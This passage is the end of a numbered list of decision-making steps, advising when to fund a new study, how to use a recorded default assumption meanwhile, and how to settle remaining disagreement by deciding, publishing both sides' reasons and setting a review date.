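6. Pay for a new study only if the what-if answers suggest that it would change votes, and if enough users send such requests to justify the cost. Use a default with a recorded assumption until the results arrive.
7. If people still disagree, make the choice, publish the reasons on both sides and set a date for looking at it again.
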